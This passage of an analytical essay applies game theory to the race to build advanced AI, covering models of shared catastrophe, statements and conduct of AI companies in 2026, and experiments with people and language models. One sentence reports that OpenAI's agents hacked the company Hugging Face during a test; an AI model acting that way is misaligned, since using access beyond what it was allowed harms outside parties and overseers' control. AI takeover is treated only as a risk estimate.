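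The estimate of harm must also describe the same event as the estimate of risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count anything that kills at least 100 million people as a catastrophe. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but his definition doesn't require it. Combining Christiano's 30 percent with the harm from human extinction therefore exaggerates the danger. If a takeover that most people survived were only twice as bad as winning is good, racing alone would still be worthwhile at a 30 percent risk.

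### When racing alone pays

The table gives the better choice for a player whose rival has paused. It covers risks from 1 percent, well below the surveys' medians, to the 30 percent derived from Christiano's figures.

| p1 | Disaster as bad as winning is good (\|D\|/W = 1) | 3 times as bad | 9 times as bad | 30 times as bad | 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Race (T > R) | Race | Race | Race | Pause (R > T) |
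| 5% | Race | Race | Race | Pause | Pause |
| 15% | Race | Race | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| 30% | Race | Pause | Pause | Pause | Pause |

A player can end up in a different cell without changing its mind about AI safety. A player that puts p1 at 5 percent and thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good would race. If it learns that a lead has only an even chance of lasting, the expected gain from winning halves, so disaster is now 18 times as bad as that gain is good, and racing alone is barely worthwhile. If racing alone also seems to bring a 1 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, the player does better to pause.

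## If the rival races, is it better to race too?

Once a rival is racing, a mutual pause is no longer possible. A player can join the race and get P, or stay out and get S. If S is higher, the game is chicken or harmony. If P is higher, it is a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock. David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that dread of losing control of AI makes no difference to this choice, though someone who feels it might expect it to favour staying out.

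### How a shared disaster cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan treats AGI as a real option, which is economists' name for the chance to make an irreversible investment at a time of one's own choosing. When the outcome is uncertain, the holder of an option usually does well to wait, because it may discover a costly mistake in time. In the model, two countries can deploy AGI, whose value V rises and falls at random. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The chance π that the AI is safe grows with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the AI isn't safe, each country suffers a disaster of size |D|. Deploying costs I, and if the AI is safe, the follower gets a share s of its value. The expected payoffs are:

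- Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)|D| − I
- Follower: sπV − (1 − π)|D|

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)|D|, is the same in both lines. It therefore drops out when a country compares leading with following, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". Leading is better once V passes the preemption threshold:

V = I / ((1 − 2s)π)

The size of the disaster doesn't appear in this formula. Its probability does, but only because an AI that is less likely to work is a less valuable prize. The survival threshold is the value at which deploying has a positive expected payoff, and it rises with the size of the disaster:

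V = (I + (1 − π)|D|) / ((1 − s)π)

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In it, each country would rather deploy than follow, even though deploying has a negative expected value. Suppose deploying costs 10, the AI is 80 percent likely to be safe, and the follower gets nothing from it. If disaster costs each country 100, the preemption threshold is 12.5 and the survival threshold is 37.5. At a value of 20, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20, so each would rather lead. A worse disaster widens the region. If it were ten times as bad, the survival threshold would rise to 262.5 while the preemption threshold stayed at 12.5.

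Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The danger there comes from striking, so countries are deterred from doing it. In *Nuclear fallacy* (Lowy Institute, 2026), a plain-language version of the argument, he says Washington and Beijing are already in the suicide region.

### Leading, following or neither

The preemption threshold compares T with S and leaves out R, the payoff when neither country deploys. The British memorandum on the Seistan railway left it out too. In the example, R is 0 for both countries, far better than −14 (T) or −20 (S). If both try to deploy at once and a coin toss decides which one leads, each has an expected payoff of −17 (P). The payoffs then rank R > T > P > S, which makes the game a stag hunt.

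This is true throughout the suicide region, which lies below the survival threshold, where deploying alone is worse than having no AGI, and above the preemption threshold, where it is better than following. Under Tan's formulas, a mutual pause is therefore also an equilibrium.

Tan answers that RAND's model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That is fair if the rival can't or won't stop. But Tan is assuming this, and the rival also fears the disaster, which gives it a reason to stop.

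The running model shows what the disaster does and doesn't affect. If the risk p is the same with one racer or two, and losing is as bad as winning is good, the two comparisons are:

- P − S = (1 − p)W
- T − R = (1 − p)W − p|D|

The possible disaster affects a player's choice only if the rival pauses, because a racing rival creates the same risk whether or not the player races. A player who isn't sure what the rival will do has to weigh both cases. In a stag hunt, pausing is better if the player's confidence that the rival will pause exceeds (1 − p)W / (p|D|). The table shows the results when winning is worth 1 and the risk of disaster is 20 percent.

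| Size of disaster (\|D\|) | Gain from joining a rival's race (P − S) | Gain from racing alone (T − R) | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | None, because racing is dominant |
| 9 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 44% |
| 90 | 0.80 | −17.20 | 4% |

A player who is certain that the rival will race does better to race too, however bad the disaster would be. But the worse the disaster, the less trust a player needs in the rival before pausing is the better choice. If the disaster's size is 90, a player should pause even if it thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that the rival will pause too. So Tan is right that a worse disaster widens the region in which countries might race against their own interests, but it also makes a pause within that region easier to reach.

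The same reasoning applies to Tan's view of warning shots, meaning AI disasters that fall short of catastrophe. He expects them to change little, because a higher estimate of |D| does not change the preemption threshold. In the running model, an accident that raised both sides' estimate of the risk from 5 to 20 percent would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Both sides might still race, but neither would want to race if the other held back.

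Tan's remedies change the payoffs. The leader could post a bond that it would forfeit if it deployed an AI without a safety certificate. The bond must be 2|D|, the disaster's cost to both countries, to make the leader wait until deployment is worth the risk to the two together. Tan concedes that nobody could post a bond large enough to cover global ruin, but he thinks a smaller one would still help. Alternatively, the leader could promise the follower a share of the gains, which would have to be 40 percent in the example. He argues that inspections would calm the early stages of a race, but that a follower might rush out an unsafe system if it learned its rival was about to finish.

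### When slowing down reduces the danger

A player can ignore the risk of disaster when deciding whether to race only if holding back wouldn't reduce it. A second racer may add danger, as in chicken. A front-runner can also reduce the danger for a while by slowing its own AI, the most advanced in the world, so Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

In that model, disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above a safety threshold, which rises at speed g. If a leader on the threshold slows from full speed to g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids a disaster rate of λ until the follower catches up. When λ is larger than (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing even if its rival never does.

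In the earlier example, where the leader did slightly better by racing at once, λ was 0.9, just below the threshold of 1. If λ is 1.2 and nothing else changes, waiting is worth about 0.322 and racing at once about 0.313. Here the greater danger deters a player who is certain that its rival will race.

This doesn't help two equally advanced firms. If one slows down, the other immediately has the most capable AI, and the danger is as great as before. So Tan's cancellation still holds between equals. The two models give different results for a leader because in Tan's, a country that waits is overtaken at once, while in this one, the follower needs time to catch up.

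Tan's game ends when somebody deploys, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other throughout. In their model, when the danger is moderate, two firms can keep a safe pace by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a racing rival. A high P relative to S usually works against a pause, but here it gives the players a way to punish cheating.

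Punishment deters cheating only if it comes soon enough. In an extension of the model, rivals see a new AI only some time after its developer has built it, so a cheat can build a lead in secret. In the example with a λ of 0.9, the formulas imply that each firm would do better to cheat if this delay were longer than 0.6 units of time. By comparison, a race would last 1.1 units on average before ending in disaster.

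In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again, Fudenberg and Koh find that stopping is always worse than racing if the rival never notices. If the rival does notice, it may stop too, which leaves the first firm with more than S. In the running model with a 20 percent risk, joining the race is worth −1.80 and staying out is worth −2.60. Stopping first is better than racing on if the chance that the rival notices and stops in time is above 31 percent. The rival will follow only if it would rather pause than race alone.

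When there are more than two developers, each may be responsible for part of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each contribute a third of the danger. In an illustrative case, all three put half of their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one of them cuts that share almost to zero, the other two slow down somewhat and the risk falls to 57 percent. If all three make the same cut, the risk falls to 6 percent.

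The laboratory that holds back alone is more likely to survive but has almost no chance of winning the commercial prize. By Gan's formulas, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, so it would rather race. However, those formulas count a catastrophe only as the loss of the company's future value, and its owners presumably also want to avoid dying. If avoiding the other harm from a catastrophe is worth more to them than about 60 percent of the company's value without the prize, holding back alone is better for them than racing. That threshold is low, but it assumes a risk of 75 percent, which Gan treats as the top of the range. It also assumes that the rivals don't speed up in response, though they do in other versions of the model.

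### How bad it would be to lose

The gain from joining a race depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. If a second racer adds no danger, the gain is (1 − p)(W − L)/2. The size of the gain determines how much trust a pause needs, and how much danger a second racer would have to add to make staying out the better choice. The next table assumes that a single racer creates a 20 percent risk of disaster, that winning is worth 1, and that disaster is worth −9.

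| Value of losing (L) | Gain from joining a race at equal risk | Confidence threshold at equal risk | Staying out is better if a second racer adds more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 17% | 2.1 points |
| −0.2 | 0.48 | 32% | 5.1 points |
| −1 | 0.80 | 44% | 8.9 points |
| −5 | 2.40 | 71% | 34.3 points |

The online essay *China Derangement Syndrome* distinguishes three very different things that people can mean when they warn about losing to China. China might conquer the world. It might win the way the United States won the Cold War, by becoming so wealthy and prestigious that other countries copy its system. Or its government might merely become so secure that nobody could overthrow it. Conquest, such as by Aschenbrenner's dictator with an army of obedient robots, belongs in the bottom row of the table or below it. A China whose government nobody can overthrow is not very different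 from the China of today, so for most Americans that kind of defeat might score close to zero.

Officials sometimes have the middle meaning in mind. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, David Sacks, as Donald Trump's AI czar, said Americans should find it unacceptable that China could outcompete them and "reap the economic and military benefits". That would be a serious loss, but preventing it wouldn't justify the same risks as preventing enslavement.

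The same three meanings look different to China's leaders. If the United States would follow a victory by trying to overthrow their government, they have a great deal to lose even if life goes on normally for most Chinese people. American talk of regime change therefore lowers L for the people who decide whether China races.

People also disagree about how good life would be under the winner. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows that a future run by the Chinese Communist Party might give most beings reasonable welfare. But it expects such a future to miss the additional value that continued moral progress could bring, which it says could be astronomical. It attributes this to the party's system of government rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and scores much better on liberalism and pluralism. On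 this view, L could be above zero but far below W, which would be a strong reason to join a race even though losing would be tolerable.

Others doubt that the gap is so large. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), by a writer who is a citizen of neither country, considers how a foreigner would fare under an AI aligned with the American constitution or with Chinese Marxism, and finds no obvious reason to prefer either side. For someone this indifferent, L equals W and joining a race gains nothing. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026) notes that AI could help any government entrench itself through surveillance and force, and that some people fear this in the United States too, perhaps after a coup. That possibility narrows the gap by making victory less attractive.

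The fear of conquest is reasonable for anyone who expects a short lead to be decisive, because a government that could never lose power again would have little reason to treat its defeated rivals well. But anyone who doubts that a lead would last should doubt it whichever side is ahead. It makes no sense to say that a Chinese lead would mean permanent subjection while an American lead would soon disappear. If a lead has only an even chance of lasting, and both sides otherwise end up where a pause would have left them, then W and L are both halved. With losing at −1, the gain from joining a race falls from 0.80 to 0.40.

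### Safety work that helps the rival

A player that stays out of a race can spend its time on safety research, and the rival may use some of it. That is why putting everything into safety beat racing in Grace's spreadsheet example, where half of the work reached the rival. Her remaining assumptions concern the outcomes:

- Besides its 7 percent chance of causing doom, AI that nobody has made safe has a 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future.
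- A mediocre future is worth either 5 percent as much as utopia or minus 5 percent. The player always chooses the good kind, but the rival has a 5 percent chance of choosing the bad kind.
- With a safe AI, the player always reaches utopia, while the rival has a 5 percent chance of ending up with a bad mediocre future instead.

In a rough reconstruction of this result, utopia is worth 1, doom is worth 0, and an unsafe AI that avoids both doom and lock-in does as well as a safe one. If the player races, its expected payoff is about 0.84. If it puts everything into safety, the rival wins with a half-safe system, and the player's expected payoff is about 0.88. In this version, safety would still be the better choice if the rival used less than half of the safety work, as long as it used at least about 18 percent.

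The assumption about the rival's values is more fragile. Grace assumes that a rival with a safe AI would achieve about 95 percent of what the player would have achieved. If that figure were below about 86 percent, racing would be the better choice. She suggested that any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal would have a similar chance of creating something like utopia. Her friends objected that the other side might be more foolish and lock in whatever values it held at the time. Neither Grace nor her friends had evidence, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could settle the question before somebody wins the race.

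The example assumes a harsher penalty for safety than it needs to, since full safety leaves the player with no chance of winning. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety affects speed far too little to decide the race, and that it isn't even clear whether it helps or hurts. Suppose full safety cut the player's chance of winning only from 50 to 40 percent. Full safety would then be worth about 0.93 in the reconstruction, and would beat racing even if the rival's success were worth only half as much as the player's own. But this is an argument for developing AI carefully while the rival hurries. A player that stopped at the self-improvement threshold and let its rival cross it would give up much more of its chance of winning, so Grace's harsher assumption is more realistic for a full pause.

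## What statements, conduct and experiments show

A race looks the same in a prisoner's dilemma as in a stag hunt, because in both games racing is the best reply to a racing rival. Suppose an observer initially considers the two games equally likely and expects suspicious players in a stag hunt to race nine times out of ten. Seeing a race should raise the observer's estimate that the game is a prisoner's dilemma only from 50 to about 53 percent.

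A developer that was confident its rivals would stop would carry on in a prisoner's dilemma but stop too in a stag hunt. No leading developer has been in that position, so the available evidence is indirect.

### What leaders and employees say

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A few days later Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

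The signatories said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported this and called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, since AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well, because both games rank slowing down together (R) above racing together (P), and racing together above slowing down alone (S). A prisoner's dilemma also requires that a laboratory would want to keep racing even if its rivals stopped, and the signatories' complaint about competitive pressure doesn't imply that.

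Some of them went further. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Somebody who thinks survival is at stake would probably not want to race if everyone else slowed down, so Gao's remark suggests a stag hunt. But employees who sign open letters may be more worried than their colleagues, and most of them don't decide whether their company races.

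The people who make the decisions have also supported a slower pace. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that his company had helped shape the wording of the letter. Dario Amodei called for pacing in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

Support for a pause is weak evidence of which game is being played, because a player in either game gains if its rivals pause, even if it plans to race. In a stag hunt, a player that has decided to race because it distrusts its rivals would still want to persuade them to pause.

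A company's support for a rule that somebody would enforce is slightly better evidence, since it counts against a deadlock. But the company may have other reasons to want the rule. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A company that is ahead might welcome a rule that preserves its lead.

Chinese leaders have also talked about the danger in general terms. At Davos in January 2025, the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can drive fast with confidence unless the brakes work. This shows some concern about control, but better safety measures can also be a reason to develop AI faster. The remark doesn't show whether China would stop if the United States did.

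### What Amodei seems to prefer

Amodei has said more than most about his preferences, which don't fit neatly into one game. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, Axios reported. Yet Amodei's November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he said he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

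A company can want a brake without wanting to use it yet, so the two positions are compatible. But it's hard to tell from the essay how Amodei ranks a mutual pause. His worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause those states don't join, whereas the benefits of AI are a reason to reject even a universal pause. If he prefers a race to a joint halt, his preferences about halting fit a deadlock game. He clearly wants a joint slowdown, so his preferences about slowing down could fit a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

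His promise to stop doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers only the case where he thinks safe AI is impossible, and almost anybody would stop if the risk were high enough. As the crossover formula showed, the game depends on whether he would race alone at the risk he actually expects. Papenhausen cited his estimate of 10 percent or more, and 10 percent is the boundary in the running model.

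Amodei may also think that his own company's AI is safer than anybody else's. A reader tried to reconstruct this reasoning in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In the reader's example, AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if your company builds it quickly but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does, so stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Amodei hasn't endorsed these numbers.

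The reader is right about stopping alone, but stopping together is better by the same numbers. The next table applies the model's usual values to these numbers and to a version in which the leader is more confident in his own company. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning.

| Risk if his company wins | Risk if the rival wins | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | −1.00 | 0 | −2.60 | −4.20 | Stag hunt |
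| 5% | 40% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.85 | −4.20 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Both leaders would refuse to stop alone and could defend the refusal in the same words, but only the first would stop if his rival did. Amodei has given some reason to think he is closer to the second. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that "with the right choices" the risks can be very small. If he expects Anthropic to make those choices, he may find racing alone attractive even though he takes the danger seriously.

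The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favors a policy that fits a stag hunt much better than a prisoner's dilemma. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says the group would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would respond to the pause by racing ahead, so the policy makes sense only to someone who thinks China might well prefer to stop. The policy's supporters don't run a laboratory or a government.

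### When each side misreads the other

Leaders may also misjudge what their rivals want. In 1993 the psychologist Scott Plous argued that the nuclear arms race was better described as a "perceptual dilemma" than as a prisoner's dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, both sides most want mutual restraint, but each believes the other most wants to arm alone.

In the running model, such a mistake could sustain an AI race. Suppose both sides put the risk at 20 percent, which gives both the payoffs of a stag hunt, but each thinks the other puts it at 5 percent. Each then expects its rival to race whatever happens, so it races too, and both get −1.80 when they could have had zero. Each also sees the other racing, which seems to confirm its belief.

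A race driven by a mistaken belief about what a rival wants looks exactly like one in which a rival really is in a prisoner's dilemma. But talking can help when the belief is mistaken, because learning what the other side wants could end the race. If Rendall and colleagues are right to doubt that China is clearly racing towards superintelligence, the American belief that China will never stop may be such a mistake.

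Researchers could find out by asking decision-makers on each side to rank the four outcomes by their own preferences, and then by what they think their rival prefers. If both sides put a mutual pause first but thought the other would rather race alone, that would be evidence of a perceptual dilemma. The answers would need some discounting, because few officials would admit that they would break a pause their rival was keeping, but they would still be more informative than another count of how many people support a slowdown.

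### What Anthropic did in 2026

Statements are easy to make, so it helps to look at decisions that require giving something up. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. This is the expected move in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock, because in all three a player whose rival races does better by racing too.

Withdrawing a promise to pause also fits chicken, though less obviously. A driver who promises to swerve tells the others they can safely drive straight, so the driver has good reason to withdraw the promise. Only harmony fits poorly, since a company that would pause whatever its rivals did would have no reason to avoid saying so.

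On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. He said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

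Taken at face value, this is restraint while rivals are racing, which would suggest chicken or harmony. The strength of that evidence depends on how far the delay sets the company back. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is about half the lead.

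But research continues during the delay, so it sets a company back much less. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median resulting delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. That is about 3 percent of a three-month lead. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might well accept a three-day delay to improve its reputation, encourage legislation or reduce the chance of an embarrassing accident.

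Better security would also help a company determined to win, because the theft of its model can quickly erase its lead. Alignment work is harder to explain as an effort to win, though even a company that intends to race alone prefers an AI that stays under control. Moving 100 people may be the bigger sacrifice, but how big depends on how long they stay away and how much of their old work AI can do.

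Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a model and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public announcement, an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't easily settle this because they don't know when the company would otherwise have started.

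In its other, more substantial experiment, Anthropic has agreed to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Two groups have estimated how much such waits would delay AI progress.

| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*: delay to superintelligence |
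|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of a rapid takeoff, so the two sets of figures are not independent. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both forecasts for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic keeps to it throughout the takeoff, when it would be most tempted to break it.

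That makes today's restraint a poor guide to later behavior. A company might keep to a two-week wait for years, then abandon it when one more model would take it across the self-improvement threshold. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post thought Amodei would be unlikely to break a safety promise now, when the gain would be small and the loss of trust large, but might do so once superintelligence was only a few months away. The comment is speculation about one man, but any developer would face the incentives it describes.

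The delay is perhaps most like that of a front-runner with enough of a lead to slow down a little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a leader may hold back while its rival catches up, and in the Leuven model a front-runner may pause even if the laggard races. OpenAI has also stopped briefly without waiting for anybody. Altman said OpenAI had to pause its model training because its agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test, Axios reported. A company has good reason to investigate its own accident in any of the games.

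A conditional offer would have been better evidence. If Anthropic had promised to extend its delay for as long as named rivals matched it, and had kept the promise when they did, it would have shown that it preferred mutual restraint (R) to racing while rivals held back (T). That preference would point to a stag hunt or harmony.

### People in a small race

Experimenters can set the payoffs, so they know which game the players are in. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. After the fifth round, the race had a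 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no risk and kept their earnings from each round.

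In a single round, the payoffs are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is a deadlock. The risk of a setback changes this over the whole race. By Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, players who always play Safe or always play Unsafe can expect these payoffs:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
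| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The race would be a prisoner's dilemma at a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 percent, and a harmony game above about 92 percent. The experiment therefore did not include a prisoner's dilemma, at least for players limited to these two strategies. Before playing Safe, a player should be at least 68 percent sure that the opponent will also play Safe if the maximum risk is 60 percent, but only 3 percent sure if it is 90 percent.

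The participants didn't respond to this difference. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's attitude to gambling would affect how often they played Unsafe, but neither prediction came true.

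One reason may be that players could mix the two choices, and occasionally playing Unsafe was very profitable. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent, a race lasts nine rounds, and one player always plays Safe. If the other does the same, its expected payoff is 59. If it plays Unsafe just once, it wins by half a step and has only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so its expected payoff is about 99. An opponent who retaliates can spoil this plan. When a tiny lead wins the whole prize, a brief violation that gives a player the lead can be worthwhile even if sustained racing would be reckless. The same would be true of breaking a pause in AI development if a lead of a few weeks settled the contest.

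Players did seem to respond to their opponent's last move. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, after allowing for the player's own last move and position in the race. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that means choosing Unsafe about 70 percent of the time. People who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead. This agrees with the Leuven model, where a laggard is harder to stop than a front-runner, but the effect of position was statistically weaker and depended on what the players had done in the previous round.

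A player in a stag hunt matches the opponent, but people also do this in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where they punish defection and reward cooperation, as Fernández Domingos and Han point out. So the matching shows that people's choices depend on each other, but not which game they think they are playing.

The findings about opponents and position are also exploratory. The two researchers looked for them after their original predictions failed, and added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. In the statistical model they planned in advance, the effect of an Unsafe opponent on a player who had just played Safe was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlations can't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

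The results are hard to apply to AI mainly because a player who finished second was safe, however reckless the winner had been. Falling behind on purpose could therefore be a good way to avoid the risk. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, that is how a player who starts Safe and then copies an Unsafe opponent does well. With self-improving AI, the loser would suffer the disaster too. The stakes were also tiny, and the participants had no board, voters or army to answer to. The experiment makes it plausible that developers will copy each other's risk-taking, but it can't show how they would weigh a danger to everybody.

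### When everyone wants the same outcome

A classic experiment from 1990 shows that people can fail to cooperate even when nobody has a reason to cheat. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil put people in groups of 14 to 16 and asked each person to choose a number from 1 to 7. The pay in dollars depended on a player's own number and the lowest number anybody in the group had chosen:

Pay = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number) − 0.10 × (own number)

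Each player earned $1.30, the highest possible pay, if everybody chose 7, and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. A player who chose 7 when another chose 1 earned only $0.10. The game is a stag hunt with many players, because each wants to match the group's lowest choice and all prefer that choice to be high.

The groups played ten rounds, and cooperation collapsed. In the last round, 72 percent of people chose 1. Pairs who played together repeatedly did much better, and most reached the best outcome.

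The size of the group explains much of the difference. Suppose the only choices are 1 and 7. A player should choose 7 if there is at least an even chance that everybody else will. A player with one partner therefore needs to be at least 50 percent sure of that partner, while a player with 14 others who decide independently needs to be about 95 percent sure of each of them.

So a race among half a dozen AI companies would be poor evidence that any of them wants to exploit a pause. They could all prefer to stop and still race because each doubts that all the others will stop. Two governments that control their own companies should find it easier to coordinate, as the pairs in the laboratory did. The comparison is loose, since the laboratory players couldn't talk or sign agreements and had only pocket money to lose. But they knew exactly what everyone would earn from each outcome, which AI developers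 don't know.

*Intelligence Rising*, a simulation game about the future of AI, is much closer to real politics. Its players act as governments and technology companies, and can negotiate. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players reached international agreements but often struggled to make them hold.

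An agreement can break down because of either temptation or distrust, so a breakdown doesn't show which game the players were in. The designers also decide how dangerous a race is when they write the rules, so the games are better evidence of how negotiations go wrong once people accept those rules than of whether the rules describe the real world.

### Language models in the same race

The choices of AI systems matter too, because these systems may advise the people who make these decisions. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human participants. Over the first five rounds, the models' average share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was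 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 56 percent for people.

Models with similar averages could still behave differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, the human players used all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on how far ahead or behind it was.

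A model's response to falling behind may depend on the character it has been asked to play. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last.

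It isn't clear that all the models understood the race, and a sensible-looking choice doesn't prove that a model compared the payoffs. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time. But it worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. They didn't report the same full test for every model, and a larger one might do much better.

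In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave differently in different games. They gave 15 models 1,535 invented scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or press ahead, while a rival faces the same choice. The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the minister's best outcome is to press ahead alone. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table gives the share of cases in which models made the choice that was best for both sides together.

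| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash usually defects in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in the stag hunt, which comes closest to textbook play. GPT-5.2 usually cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and defects in the stag hunt. Claude 4.5 Opus mostly cooperates in both games, and Grok 4.1 Fast mostly defects in both. Someone trying to identify the game from the models' choices alone would often get it wrong.

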